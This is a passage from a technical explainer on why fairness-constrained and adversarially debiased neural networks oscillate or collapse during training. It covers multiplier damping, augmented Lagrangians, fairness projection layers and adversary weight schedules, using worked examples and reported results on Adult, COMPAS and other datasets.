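Kliachkin and colleagues got results consistent with this analysis when they tuned a multiplier method on the Oklahoma income data. With both step sizes at 0.05, the validation loss averaged 0.456 with a standard deviation of 0.096. Reducing only the multiplier's step size to 0.01 lowered the average loss to 0.422 and the standard deviation to 0.010. The variation in the violation also fell, from 0.062 to 0.010.

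#### A spiral with no curvature

The damping comes from the curvature of the loss, so the worst case is a direction in which the loss is flat but the gap still changes. Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020), in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, point out that large networks can represent many accurate models that behave differently. Nearly flat directions of this kind may therefore be common.

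The simplest example is the product $\lambda w$, with the constraint $w=0$ and a multiplier that can take either sign. If both numbers update at the same time with a step of 0.1, then

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-0.1\lambda_t,\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+0.1w_t,$$

and therefore

$$w_{t+1}^2+\lambda_{t+1}^2=1.01\,(w_t^2+\lambda_t^2).$$

The distance from the solution grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 0.5%, at every step, so it doubles roughly every 140 steps. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but do not reverse it.

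Updating the multiplier first, then using its new value to update the parameter, stops the growth. The pair then travels around an ellipse but still never reaches the solution. Sohrabi and colleagues recommend this alternating order for constrained training, partly because it adds no computation, as the program still measures the loss and the gap only once per step.

Alternation also helps when the loss has curvature. In the quadratic model, simultaneous updates make the swings grow once $pb^2$ exceeds $a$. With alternating updates, the swings shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\eta a}$ per step, whatever the multiplier's step size, as long as the steps stay below the curvature limit for ordinary training.

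### Adding damping to the multiplier

Engineers have long faced the same problem with thermostats and cruise control. A controller that responds only to accumulated error, known as integral control, tends to overshoot. The standard remedy is a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and the combination is a PI controller. For a multiplier, the update becomes

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_t+p\,g_t+\kappa\,(g_t-g_{t-1})\big).$$

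The last term looks at whether the violation is growing or shrinking. In the continuous-time model it changes the equation to

$$s^2+(a+\kappa b^2)s+kb^2=0,$$

so it adds $\kappa b^2$ to the damping. The example stops oscillating at κ = 3. If the first step uses accumulation alone, the multiplier then peaks at 0.87 instead of 1.76, and the gap comes within 0.05 of the limit by step 24 without ever crossing it. The multiplier begins to fall after step 9, when the gap is still 0.53, because the violation is already shrinking fast enough.

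Momentum has the opposite effect. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that ordinary positive momentum on the multiplier is equivalent to a PI controller with a negative κ, combined with averaging. Momentum therefore pushes the multiplier up more strongly when the violation is already shrinking. Applying the network's usual optimiser to the multiplier can thus make the swings worse.

In a test on a small classification problem with 70 constraints, one for each training example, gradient ascent, momentum and Adam all failed to reach the correct multipliers, while the PI controller succeeded. Every method that did not diverge still classified all the examples correctly, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

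#### The test on census data

For their fairness experiment, Sohrabi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on the Adult dataset. They divided people into ten groups by race and gender and required each group's rate of positive predictions to equal the overall rate. They trained the network on batches of 512 people but updated the multipliers only once per pass through the data, using rates measured on the full training set.

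Without constraints, the worst group's rate differed from the overall rate by 20 percentage points. Both the usual algorithm and the PI controller cut this to about 1.7 points. The PI controller did so faster and reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 89% for the usual algorithm. But the unpenalised networks that Han and colleagues tested on Adult reached about 85%, so a network at 92.4% has probably memorised some of its training examples.

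The PI controller achieved this result only when its proportional term used a long running average of the violations, with a weight of 0.99 on the past. Without averaging, the multipliers became noisy and training was unstable. The violation measurements covered the whole training set, so this noise must have come from changes in the network between passes rather than from small samples.

In the one-parameter example, the proportional term is much more sensitive to noise than accumulation is. If each measurement of the gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, this noise moves the multiplier by about 0.02 per step through accumulation alone, and by about 0.21 through the proportional term with κ = 3. The proportional term's movements largely cancel over time because the term depends on differences between successive measurements, but they make each step less reliable.

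Sohrabi and colleagues suspect the remaining 1.7 points also come from sampling. Different mini-batches may require different changes to the network, so small steps keep disturbing the balance.

#### Resetting the multiplier

Another remedy, the dual restart, sets the multiplier to zero as soon as the gap falls below the limit. This removes the accumulated excess, and in the experiment on layer size it worked almost as well as the PI controller.

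A restart suits a limit that the network would keep meeting without a penalty, but a fairness limit usually needs a continuing one. In the one-parameter example, a restart after step 9 removes both the excess weight and the 0.8 that holds the gap in place. The gap climbs back to 0.49 by step 16, and the build-up begins again. A noisy measurement can also trigger a restart when the network has not met the limit.

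### When no weight produces the right model

Damping helps only if there is a correct multiplier to converge to, and with neural networks there may be none. Suppose training can reach three models and the limit on the fairness gap is 0.05.

| Model | Loss | Gap | Loss + gap (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

Model C is the best model that meets the limit, but minimizing the total loss doesn't produce it at any weight λ. Model A has the lowest total loss when λ is below 1, and model B does when λ is above 1. Because λ rises while the network is at A and falls while it is at B, training alternates between them. Fixing λ would stop the alternation but still wouldn't produce C.

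Chen and colleagues reported a similar pattern on COMPAS, using records of 6,172 criminal defendants. They trained a network with 201 hidden units to predict reoffending and required equal recall (the true positive rate) for Black and white defendants. They enforced this with two constraints, one in each direction, and capped the multipliers at 1. The loss and both groups' recalls oscillated during training.

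| Model | Training recall, Black | Training recall, white | Test recall, Black | Test recall, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 59.1% | 39.6% | 50.0% | 28.9% |
| Final constrained model | 71.7% | 46.0% | 66.1% | 36.8% |
| Random choice between two saved models | 55.6% | 55.4% | 48.8% | 41.4% |
| Random choice among all saved models | 49.9% | 52.0% | 46.3% | 41.0% |

On the training data, the final constrained model had a larger recall gap (25.7 points) than the unconstrained model (19.5 points). But when the researchers kept two models from the run and chose between them at random for each prediction, the training gap almost disappeared, because one model's advantage for Black defendants offset the other's advantage for white defendants. On the test data, this combination was 66.0% accurate, about the same as the unconstrained model, but a gap of 7.4 points remained.

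Chen and colleagues conclude that the oscillation comes from violating the two constraints in turn, and that no single model exists for training to settle on. The experiment does not establish the second point, because the one-parameter example also oscillates even though it has a solution. A run with a slower or better-damped multiplier would help distinguish overshoot from the lack of a solution.

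A random choice also has costs. Two defendants with identical records can receive different predictions, and an organisation must store and run several models.

#### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared term, which can make a model such as C the best choice. For one constraint and a positive coefficient γ, it is

$$L+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big(\max(0,\lambda+\gamma g)^2-\lambda^2\Big).$$

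With λ = 1 and γ = 20, models A and B both score 0.475, while C has the best (lowest) score, 0.470. The squared term increases the penalty for A's violation and reduces B's benefit from going far below the limit. In this example, any γ above 16 gives C the best score.

The gradient is $\nabla L+\max(0,\lambda+\gamma g)\nabla g$, so the update depends on both the stored multiplier and γ times the current violation. Near a solution, the γ term adds $\gamma b^2$ to the damping, as a PI controller adds $\kappa b^2$. It also adds the same amount to the curvature of the objective, so a very large γ brings back the step-size problem of a heavy fixed penalty.

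*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) compared the ordinary and augmented versions on COMPAS. Its constraints limited how much a prediction could change when only a person's recorded gender or race changed. With the same settings, the augmented version produced much smoother multipliers. The ordinary version oscillated most on the constraints that were hardest to meet.

Boero and colleagues report that the share of predictions that changed when the recorded gender changed fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. They don't name the baseline in that sentence, but the sentence before it compares the final models of the two constrained methods, so the baseline is most likely the ordinary Lagrangian, not a network without constraints. The figures measure how often individual predictions change, not the gap in positive rates between men and women.

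Choosing at random among the ordinary method's saved models gave accuracy and fairness similar to those of the augmented method's final model. The augmented method's practical advantage is that it needs only one model.

Boero and colleagues also prove that the augmented method approaches the best model that meets the limits. Their proof requires the updates to come ever closer to the lowest possible value of the objective for the current multipliers. Gradient descent on a neural network may not do this, so the result explains why the method can help but does not guarantee that a given run will succeed.

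#### Keeping noise out of the running total

The multiplier accumulates mini-batch noise along with real violations. If the measured gap has a random error of 0.1 and $p$ is 0.4, chance alone can shift the multiplier by about 0.4 over a hundred updates, unless the network's response corrects it in time. That shift is half the multiplier's correct value in the one-parameter example.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, separate the number that acts on the network from the number that the program remembers. With $u$ as the stored multiplier and $f$ as a fraction between 0 and 1, each step computes

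$$\lambda=\max(0,\ u+\gamma g),\qquad u\leftarrow u+f(\lambda-u).$$

The network responds to λ, and the memory moves a fraction $f$ of the way towards λ at each step. Setting $f=1$ gives the standard augmented Lagrangian update, which copies all the noise in λ into the memory. With $f=0.1$, only a tenth of that noise enters the memory at each step.

While the constraint is active, $\lambda-u$ equals $\gamma g$, so the stored multiplier still accumulates violations, at a rate of $f\gamma$. Once the gap is far enough below the limit for $\lambda$ to reach zero, the stored multiplier instead shrinks by a fraction $f$ at every step. This clears out old violations gradually, whereas a restart discards them all at once.

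This does not protect the network itself from measurement noise, because λ still contains γ times the latest measurement. Liu, Hu and colleagues therefore offer an optional running average of the measurements. They also offer automatic scaling for constraints of different sizes. In tests that included a neural network for fair ranking, they report steadier multipliers and better control of violations, with competitive performance on the main objective. Their convergence proof covers strongly convex losses with linear constraints, not neural networks.

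### Limits that training cannot meet

If every model that training can reach breaks the limit by at least $v$, each update adds at least $pv$ to the multiplier, which grows without bound. The penalty eventually dominates, even though the developer never chose a large weight, and the result may be a collapse or numerical overflow.

Noise alone can make a limit impossible to meet. In the earlier example with about five minority members per comparison, the absolute gap measured in a batch averaged 0.19 even though the true gap was zero. With a limit of 0.05, the multiplier would keep rising by an average of $0.14p$ per update. Using the signed gap, with one multiplier for each direction, avoids this problem because positive and negative errors cancel over time.

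A cap on the multiplier also prevents runaway growth. But if the correct multiplier is larger than the cap, the network will keep violating the fairness limit. Chen and colleagues' theoretical bounds have the same trade-off, since raising the cap tightens the bound on the violation but loosens the bound on the loss.

### Are limits better than fixed weights?

The main argument for limits is that they let people state a fairness requirement directly. A gap of at most five points means the same thing on any dataset, whereas a penalty weight of 3 does not. With several requirements, a developer can set a limit for each instead of searching for a combination of weights that satisfies them all. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien made the general case in a 2025 position paper, *Adopt Constraints Over Penalties in Deep Learning*. Kliachkin and colleagues cite it in support of their finding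 that the choice of penalty weight λ affected both the trade-off between accuracy and fairness and how hard the network was to train.

Their benchmark directly compared four constrained algorithms on the Oklahoma data, with a limit of 0.005 on the gap in losses. Two used an augmented Lagrangian, one of them with an extra term that keeps the parameters close to a running average of their past values. The third, the switching subgradient method, has no multiplier. It takes a step to reduce the loss when the measured violation is within a tolerance, and a step to reduce the violation otherwise. The fourth, Stochastic Ghost, solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that lowers the loss while respecting a simplified version of the constraint.

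The table shows averages over ten runs on the test data. The gap in positive rates is the average distance of the two groups from their mean, so the difference between the groups is twice as large. The last column shows the same comparison for people with the same true label.

| Method | Error | Gap in positive rates | Gap given the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 20.9% | 9.8 points | 15.5 points |
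| Fixed penalty | 21.1% | 9.1 points | 14.1 points |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 5.8 points | 11.4 points |
| Augmented Lagrangian with averaging | 22.3% | 8.3 points | 10.8 points |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 10.3 points | 16.8 points |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 8.6 points | 12.3 points |

Three of the constrained methods narrowed both gaps more than the fixed penalty did, but all three made more errors. Kliachkin and colleagues judge the two augmented Lagrangian methods the best compromise. The version without averaging did worse on a further criterion, sufficiency, with a test gap of 22.1 points, compared with 6.1 without any fairness term.

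The comparison also puts the fixed penalty at a disadvantage, because it used a weight of 3, at which a partial collapse occurred in the earlier sweep. In that sweep, a weight of 1 gave a lower validation loss than all 12 settings of the augmented Lagrangian methods, and a smaller average violation than nine of them. With five marital groups in Virginia, where the weight suited the task better, the fixed penalty and the constrained methods performed about equally well. The penalised network met every limit on the training data but eventually broke the limit for divorced people on the test data.

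Using a limit doesn't remove the need for tuning either. A multiplier has a step size and often a damping coefficient, an averaging period and a cap. The losses of the augmented Lagrangian methods varied fairly little across their settings, from 0.42 to 0.46. Stochastic Ghost had so many settings that Kliachkin and colleagues call it difficult to tune, and its losses ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. For the switching method on the Oklahoma data, they found no setting that both met the limit and kept the loss competitive. Reducing the step size for the constraint from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the loss from 0.626 to 0.469 but raised the violation from zero to 0.018.

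Theory does not settle the choice either. Training a typical network under fairness limits involves a non-convex objective, functions with kinks, and limits that can only be estimated from samples. Kliachkin and colleagues found no algorithm with a convergence guarantee for this general case. Only three of the methods they reviewed allow for inequality limits estimated from samples, and each makes other assumptions that a standard network can violate.

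Limits seem better than fixed weights for stating a requirement and adapting to new data, but the evidence does not show that they produce better models than a well-chosen weight. In the one-parameter example, a fixed λ of 0.8 brings the gap to 0.2 without any swings. A developer could use constrained training to find roughly the right weight and then hold it fixed, but this would fail where no single weight selects the desired model.

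### Building the limit into the network

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, enforce a limit without any penalty weight during training. They add a final layer that takes the network's outputs for a whole batch, $z$, and replaces them with the closest set of outputs that meets the limit:

$$\hat y=\arg\min_q \|q-z\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad |m_1(q)-m_0(q)|\le\varepsilon,$$

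where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the two groups' average outputs.

With two groups and one limit, the layer shifts each group's outputs by a constant. Suppose a batch has 80 people from one group and 20 from the other, the gap is 0.30 and the limit is 0.10. To remove the excess 0.20 with the smallest total change, the layer shifts the larger group's outputs by 0.04 and the smaller group's by 0.16 in the opposite direction.

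The training loss uses the adjusted outputs, and the gradient passes back through the layer. Where the limit is active, the layer removes the part of the gradient that would change the gap and leaves the rest unchanged. It cannot make the gradient larger, so it does not add the exploding gradients that a heavy penalty can cause. But it does not train the network to close the gap in its original outputs. The layer has to stay in place after training, and it needs each person's group as an input.

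Troxell and colleagues tested the layer in five types of network on two image tasks, detecting smiles and judging whether a person is over 30. They compared it with fixed penalties and with making the same adjustment only after training. The fairness limits, measured on average logits, were very tight at 0.001 for smiles and 0.0001 for age.

| Method | Accuracy, smiles | Accuracy, age |
|---|---|---|
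| Layer during training | 81–92% | 67–81% |
| Adjustment after training | 81–89% | 67–77% |
| Fixed penalty | 50% | 55% |

The layer was the most accurate method for every network on both tasks. The penalised networks appear to have collapsed, since all five types had almost the same accuracy, which was close to what a network would get by giving everyone the same answer. In a separate test on small-business loans, Troxell and colleagues confirm that a heavily penalised network predicted the same class for every applicant.

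These results apply more to tight limits than to penalties in general. Troxell and colleagues chose the penalty weights mainly to meet the limit. A penalised network has to produce a tiny gap on unseen data through its parameters alone, while the layer can measure and correct the outputs it receives. Adjustment after training has the same advantage, so it is a better comparison for the layer, whose gain over it was usually between 2% and 5%.

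The layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of 32 artificial datasets, depending on the batch sizes, but with large batches it fell behind on six to eight datasets whose outputs had to stay within a narrow range. Troxell and colleagues suggest that training inside such a small permitted region is harder, and that adjusting the outputs afterwards may avoid poor local minima. The layer also handles only limits that are linear in the outputs, so it can restrict a gap in average scores but not a gap in rates of yes-or-no decisions.

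Small batches also cause problems once the model is in use. A single applicant has no gap to correct, and forcing equal averages on four or five people would distort their scores. Troxell and colleagues therefore bring back a multiplier, which rises when recent batches exceed the limit and falls when they do not. It determines how strongly the layer adjusts the next batch. Individual batches may then break the limit, and the guarantee applies only to the average violation over a long run of batches.

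## Why is training against an adversary prone to diverge?

Training against an adversary, usually called adversarial debiasing, uses a penalty whose gradient depends on what the adversary has learned so far about predicting people's groups. The gradient therefore keeps changing during training, and it can have the wrong size or direction even when the penalty's weight is well chosen.

### The update rule

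*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes the best-known version. The first network, the predictor, has parameters $W$ and a classification loss $L_P$. The adversary has parameters $U$ and a loss $L_A$, its cross-entropy in predicting the group. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the predictor's score. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label, so the score helps only if it contains information about the group that the label does not.

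At each step, the adversary moves down the gradient of its own loss. The predictor moves in the direction opposite to

$$\nabla_W L_P-\mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P-\alpha\nabla_W L_A.$$

The first term is the ordinary task gradient. The second removes its component along the adversary's gradient, so that learning the task does not make the group easier to guess. The third, scaled by the penalty weight α, pushes the predictor towards parameters that increase the adversary's loss.

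Suppose the task gradient is (1, 1), the adversary's gradient is (1, 0) and α is 0.5. Without the projection, the predictor would move in the direction (−0.5, −1), which lowers the adversary's loss despite the penalty. The projection changes the direction to (0.5, −1), which raises that loss. With the projection, a small enough step raises the adversary's loss at any positive α, but it can also raise the classification loss, as it does in this example once α exceeds 1.

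The projection removes the task gradient's whole component along the adversary's gradient, even when that component would have made the group harder to guess. The two remaining parts of the step are at right angles, so they cannot cancel each other. With a smooth fixed penalty, the task and penalty gradients do cancel when training settles. Near a fair model, the adversary's gradient is small and its direction depends mostly on sampling noise. The projection then removes an almost arbitrary direction and leaves most of the task gradient in place, which can reopen the gap between groups.

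Zhang and colleagues assume that both networks converge and prove that the adversary then gains nothing from the predictor's output. The proof also assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in $U$ and concave in $W$, which they acknowledge is not true of most neural networks.

### A penalty that lags behind

The one-parameter example shows what happens when the adversary is out of date. The classification loss is again ½(w−1)² and the gap is $w$. Give the adversary a single parameter $u$ and the loss $C-uw+\tfrac12u^2$, where $C$ is a constant. Its best choice is $u=w$. An adversary that always made this choice would produce the fixed penalty ½w², apart from a constant. But a real adversary learns in steps, and the predictor responds to its current state. Without the projection, the updates are

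$$w\leftarrow w-\eta(w-1+\lambda u),\qquad u\leftarrow u+\eta_A(w-u).$$

Suppose λ = 5, both step sizes are 0.1, and training starts from $w=1$ and $u=0$. With the fixed penalty, the gap falls smoothly from 1 to 0.17. With the adversary, the gap is still 0.86 after three steps, passes zero at the tenth and reaches −0.15 before it turns back. At the tenth step $u$ is still 0.34, so the predictor keeps correcting a gap that no longer exists. The same kind of feedback causes a Lagrange multiplier to spiral.

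When both networks update at the same time, these swings die out only if

$$\lambda<\frac1\eta+\frac1{\eta_A}-1.$$

With both step sizes at 0.1, the limit on the weight is 19, so training diverges at a weight of 100. With both at 0.01, the limit is 199, and training converges at the same weight. Updating the networks in turn also raises the limit in this example, from 19 to 361 at a step size of 0.1.

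An out-of-date adversary can also leave the predictor's objective with no minimum. The predictor cannot push a fully adapted adversary's loss above the level reached by guessing from the overall group shares. If the adversary is not updated, however, its cross-entropy loss can grow without limit. For example, if it has learned that large values of a hidden feature indicate men, the predictor can keep raising the adversary's loss by reversing that feature and making it larger. The adversary's later updates then push the predictor the other way. This runaway is mainly a risk when the adversary reads logits or a hidden layer, because a score between 0 and 1 limits how large the adversary's loss can get.

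#### Adversaries that are too strong or too weak

When an adversary assigns 99% probability to the correct group, the predictor can learn little from it. The derivative of the adversary's cross-entropy with respect to its logit has a magnitude of 0.01, compared with 0.5 when it assigns both groups equal probability. The penalty's gradient can therefore almost vanish when the output reveals the group most clearly. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, a guide to an open-source library of fairness methods, lists diminishing gradients as a common difficulty and suggests that training the adversary too well relative to the predictor may cause them. An income score alone rarely identifies someone's sex with 99% certainty, so the problem is more likely when the adversary's input is a hidden layer.

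A weak adversary misses differences that a stronger one would find. In the earlier example, every woman scored 0.4 and the men scored either 0.1 or 0.7. A logistic regression given only these scores learns nothing because the two groups have equal averages, so the penalty vanishes. A slightly more flexible adversary could learn that a score of 0.4 always belongs to a woman.

When an adversary performs no better than chance, the predictor may be fair, or the adversary may be too weak or faulty. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that predict students' answers, checked for a fault by lowering the fairness penalty's weight. At a weight of 1, the adversary's loss stayed within 0.005 of its chance level. At 0.1, the loss in one type of model fell to 0.666, below the chance level of 0.692, so the adversary could learn. In another type, the adversary learned nothing even at the lower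 weight.

### The census experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on the Adult dataset, aiming for equalized odds between men and women. Their predictor was a logistic regression, not a deep network, and the adversary was nearly as simple. It multiplied the score's logit by a learned number of at least 1, which could turn the score into nearly a yes-or-no decision. It then predicted the person's sex from the result and the true label. They trained both models with Adam.

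At first, training ran into local minima and often ended closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Increasing α during training helped. α was set to √t at step $t$, and the predictor's step size was reduced in proportion to 1/t to avoid divergence, so their product tends to zero as 1/√t.

| | Women, no adversary | Women, with adversary | Men, no adversary | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
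| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The remaining gaps between women and men, 0.5 and 1.1 percentage points, were not statistically significant, but much of the equality came from extra errors. The debiased model correctly identified only two more high-earning women, while wrongly labelling 193 more women as high earners. It also missed 222 more high-earning men, although it wrongly labelled 164 fewer men as high earners.

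These figures come from one model trained with the adversary and one without, so they do not show how often the schedule works. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as hard to get right and warn that the wrong settings make it diverge quickly.

#### Why a weight of 100 can be stable

Under this schedule, α reaches 100 at step 10,000. By then the step size is a ten-thousandth of its first value, so the product of α and the step size is a hundredth of what it was at the start. A weight of 100 can therefore be stable if the step size has shrunk enough.

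Part of that stability may come from how little the predictor changes. With Adam, the length of a step depends mainly on the learning rate and very little on α. The learning rates from step 100 to step 10,000 add up to less than five times the initial learning rate, so the predictor must do much of its learning before α becomes large.

Other experiments have used different schedules. *fAux* (2022), a study of tests for individual fairness, chose a weight of 100 because it gave good results on synthetic data, then used it on real datasets. It trained the adversary for three epochs per predictor iteration to counter instability. *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification* instead shrank the weight as 0.1/√t, whereas Zhang's schedule increases it. Over 100 iterations on Adult, this too converged to high accuracy with similar rates of positive predictions for the two groups, so training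 can converge without a rising weight.

Outside fairness research, *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (2019) found that the reversed gradient was noisy and could interfere with learning. To stabilize early training, the paper started the adversarial weight at zero and increased it linearly.

### Failures in Fairlearn's examples

Fairlearn implements the update rule of Zhang and colleagues. Its documentation warns of divergence, diminishing gradients and mode collapse, by which it means that the predictor gives everyone the same answer. Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning*, a worked example on the Adult dataset, calls mode collapse "a real problem on this dataset" and describes both networks as stuck in a local minimum that favours one class.

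The documentation does not explain the trap in detail, but it may work much as it does with a fixed penalty. The predictor's first useful steps would open a gap in predictions between men and women, the adversary would detect it, and a heavy penalty would reverse those steps.

Training against an adversary can also make the gap between groups wider than it would be without a penalty. In Fairlearn's basic example, which leaves most settings at their defaults, the model predicts a high income for 51.5% of men and 2.1% of women. This 49-point gap is about three times that of an ordinary model. The documentation calls the accuracy quite good, at 91% for women and 72% for men, but also points out the large disparity.

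The tuned example raises α as 0.3√t and multiplies the step size by 0.995 at each step. Fairlearn checks the model every 50 steps and stops training when accuracy exceeds 80%, the demographic parity gap is below 3 percentage points and the model still predicts both outcomes. The model predicted a high income for 60% of people at the first check, 5% at the second and 9% at the third, when training stopped.

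On the test data, this model was 80.6% accurate, with a gap of 3.3 points, just outside the target. It predicted a high income for only 9% of people, although about a quarter had one, so it was still close to giving everyone the same answer.

This schedule also differs from Zhang's in that the product of α and the step size rises for about the first 100 steps before falling toward zero. When training stopped at step 150, the product was still nearly six times its starting value, so the schedule could not yet have had much of its intended stabilizing effect.

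The library's guide reports another run with the same schedule, possibly from a different version of the software. Its accuracy was similar, at 80.1%, but the model predicted a high income for 26% of women and 13% of men, a gap of 12.7 points in the opposite direction from usual. Training had overshot, as in the one-parameter example, and stopped or settled with the gap reversed.

### Differences between repeated runs

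Single runs cannot show how reliable a method is. In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) trained many adversarial models on Adult and COMPAS. They varied the networks' depth, the predictor's step size, the length of training and the number of adversary updates per predictor update. For each combination, they varied the adversary's weight and ran every setting five times.

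One study compared Zhang's method and a later adversarial method with an anchored version of Zhang's. The anchored version keeps an accurate model fixed and uses adversarial training only to adjust a second network that corrects the first model's logit.

At each level of fairness, the best models from all three methods had similar accuracy. The anchored models generally varied less and were more accurate on average. Begley and colleagues attribute the wider spread of the other methods to training that jumps between local minima instead of settling in one. But their plots pool all the settings, so the spread reflects poor choices of settings as well as chance. The plots do not show how much five runs with identical settings differed or at which weight the instability began.

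The clearest failures appeared under strict limits on equalized odds. On Adult, the most accurate model from Zhang's method scored 84.3% with a limit of 2 points, but 75.4% with a limit of 1 point. On COMPAS, accuracy dropped from 73.5% to 53.1% when the limit tightened from 1 point to half a point. Begley and colleagues identify the models with the two low scores as constant predictors. Anchored models still reached 83.5% on Adult within 1 point and 72.4% on COMPAS within half a point, so useful models existed at those limits.

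Zhang's method did not collapse in this way under demographic parity, where it kept about 83% accuracy on Adult with a gap of at most half a point. It also produced more models with gaps below 1 point than the anchored version did, on both datasets and for both fairness criteria, although some of these may have been constant predictors. Anchoring may therefore give steadier results partly by keeping training away from the fairest models.

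When Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on Adult, adversarial debiasing left an average demographic parity gap of 16.3 points, with a standard deviation of 7.5. That is hardly better than using no penalty, whereas the absolute-gap penalty cut the gap to 1.3 points, with a standard deviation below 1. Accuracy also varied more under adversarial debiasing, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising adversarial objectives. A better-tuned adversary might have done better, since Zhang's method achieved much smaller gaps in experiments by Begley and colleagues.

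Results can vary between runs even when every run starts from the same parameters and uses the same data. *Towards Fair Representation Learning in Knowledge Graph with Stable Adversarial Debiasing* (Wang, Khalili and Zhang, 2022) repeated each experiment ten times in this way. The network predicted film ratings, and the adversary guessed the viewer's gender. The equalized-odds gap had a standard deviation of 1.31 points across runs. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can magnify its input, reduced this to 0.73 with almost no change in accuracy.

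Wang and colleagues attribute the variation between identical runs entirely to adversarial training, but their baseline network, which had no adversary, varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.76 points. Ten runs are also too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, so the benefit of spectral normalisation is uncertain. Their claim that Zhang's shrinking step size is very sensitive to tuning is better supported, as the Fairlearn runs suggest the same.

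### Adding a fixed penalty as a safeguard

Instability has led some developers to replace the adversary. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) reports that adversarial training performed well but was hard to engineer because it was unstable, so the researchers instead penalized the correlation between the model's output and the group. Adversarial debiasing is still often used for comparison, including in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*.

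*FairITR* keeps the adversary and adds the squared-covariance penalty as a safeguard. Its network chooses a treatment for each person, and a linear adversary is trained to predict the person's group from the last hidden layer. The penalty acts on the network's output and does not depend on what the adversary has learned, so it can still reduce the gap between the groups' average outputs while the adversary is out of date.

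The two weights had different effects when tested on data from 64,000 customers, each assigned to one of three marketing strategies. The groups compared were customers who had bought women's merchandise in the previous year and customers who had not. As the covariance weight rose from 0.01 to 10, the difference in how the groups were treated shrank steadily, to about 2 points. With the adversary, fairness was best at a weight of 0.05 and generally got worse above that, while the value of the chosen treatments also tended to fall.

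*FairITR* suggests that large adversary weights amplify instability. This is plausible, but the paper reports results only for finished models, not how much they fluctuated during training. The adversary and the covariance penalty work better together, since removing either increased the disparity on both datasets tested. This shows that the covariance penalty improves average fairness, but not that it prevents failed runs.

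The best adversary weight was also ten times higher, at 0.5, on the study's two other datasets, which cover hospital and stroke patients. In *When Popularity Fails* (2026), a study of recommender systems, training was stable at a weight of 0.001, converged more slowly at 0.01 and became unstable at 0.1, where both accuracy and fairness fell.

*Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) instead updates the weight automatically after each pass through the data, in proportion to the measured gap. It also uses networks built from smooth curves, whose outputs cannot change abruptly when their inputs change slightly. This should limit sudden jumps, but the adjustable weight adds a second source of delayed feedback to the adversary's.

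### Must a large weight destabilise training?

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample. A tabular foundation model learns from many datasets in advance. Given some labelled rows from a new table, it can predict the missing labels in other rows without further training.

The researchers trained their model on 300,000 synthetic datasets, picking a random column in each to serve as the sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. One output of the network predicted the label and another predicted this attribute. A gradient reversal layer between the second output and the shared network multiplied the gradient by −1, so the second output learned to detect the attribute while the shared network learned to make detection harder.

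Kenfack and colleagues followed training at λ = 0.7 and λ = 25 and compared both with a similar model that had no fairness term. They measured accuracy and fairness at regular checkpoints and averaged the results over ten real tasks. Both penalised models became fairer than the comparison model very early and remained so. At λ = 0.7, accuracy ended close to that of the comparison model. At λ = 25, accuracy stayed lower, but the fairness gaps were by far the smallest. The curves wavered slightly but showed no sign of divergence.

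The finished models also changed gradually with λ. The table shows averages over 120 tasks based on US census surveys.

| λ | Accuracy | AUC | Gap in positive rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.754 | 7.7 points | 6.5 points |
| 1 | 72.6% | 0.751 | 7.5 points | 6.4 points |
| 10 | 71.1% | 0.743 | 6.3 points | 5.1 points |
| 25 | 68.8% | 0.731 | 5.9 points | 2.5 points |

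There was no general collapse at λ = 25, since the AUC was 0.731 and a constant score would give 0.5. The adversary was not simply out of date either. On an income task, Kenfack and colleagues trained new classifiers to recover the sensitive attribute from the finished network's internal representation. Their average AUC was 0.542, close to chance, compared with 0.746 when the network was trained without a fairness term.

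The optimiser probably helps explain the stability. Kenfack and colleagues used a variant of Adam with a step size of 0.0001 and report that it kept training stable across the weights they tried. Because Adam rescales gradients, a weight of 25 changes the direction of the shared network's steps much more than their length. The adversary's output layers also keep learning at about the same speed, whatever the weight.

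The experiment shows that training can remain stable at λ = 25, but not how strongly the penalty dominated. A randomly chosen column may be hard to predict from the others, which would make the adversary's gradient small and could keep the gradient ratio modest even at λ = 25. Averaging over ten tasks could also hide swings on individual ones.

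## How can one tell which failure is happening?

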